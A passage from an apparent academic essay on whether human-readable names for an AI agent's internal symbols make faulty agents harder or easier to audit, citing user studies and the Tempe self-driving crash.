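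The closest experimental evidence is Siu and colleagues' finding that people tended to approve faulty rules and were confident about it. But their experiment did not vary the names, so it can't show that familiar words caused the mistake. A direct test would give two groups the same faulty agent, with its symbols for pedestrians and red lights swapped. One group would see the ordinary names and the other would see labels such as G0034. If the first group trusted the agent more and found the fault less often, that would show that the ordinary names made the agent harder to audit. None of the studies above made this comparison.

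The main reply is that people can more easily tell when a symbol is wrong if it has a name. When Kenny and colleagues' screen indicated a stopped vehicle on an empty road, the driver could look through the windscreen and see the mistake. Nobody could check *ReShap*'s F13 this way, because a person who sees a value of 6.81 doesn't know what to compare it with in the game.

This advantage depends on someone having the time and means to inspect the symbols. An engineer can replay a recorded scene as often as needed, and a safety driver on a closed road can repeat a test. In Tempe, the wrong classes changed several times in less than six seconds. An operator could not have read and corrected them that quickly, so only the investigators could use the class names.
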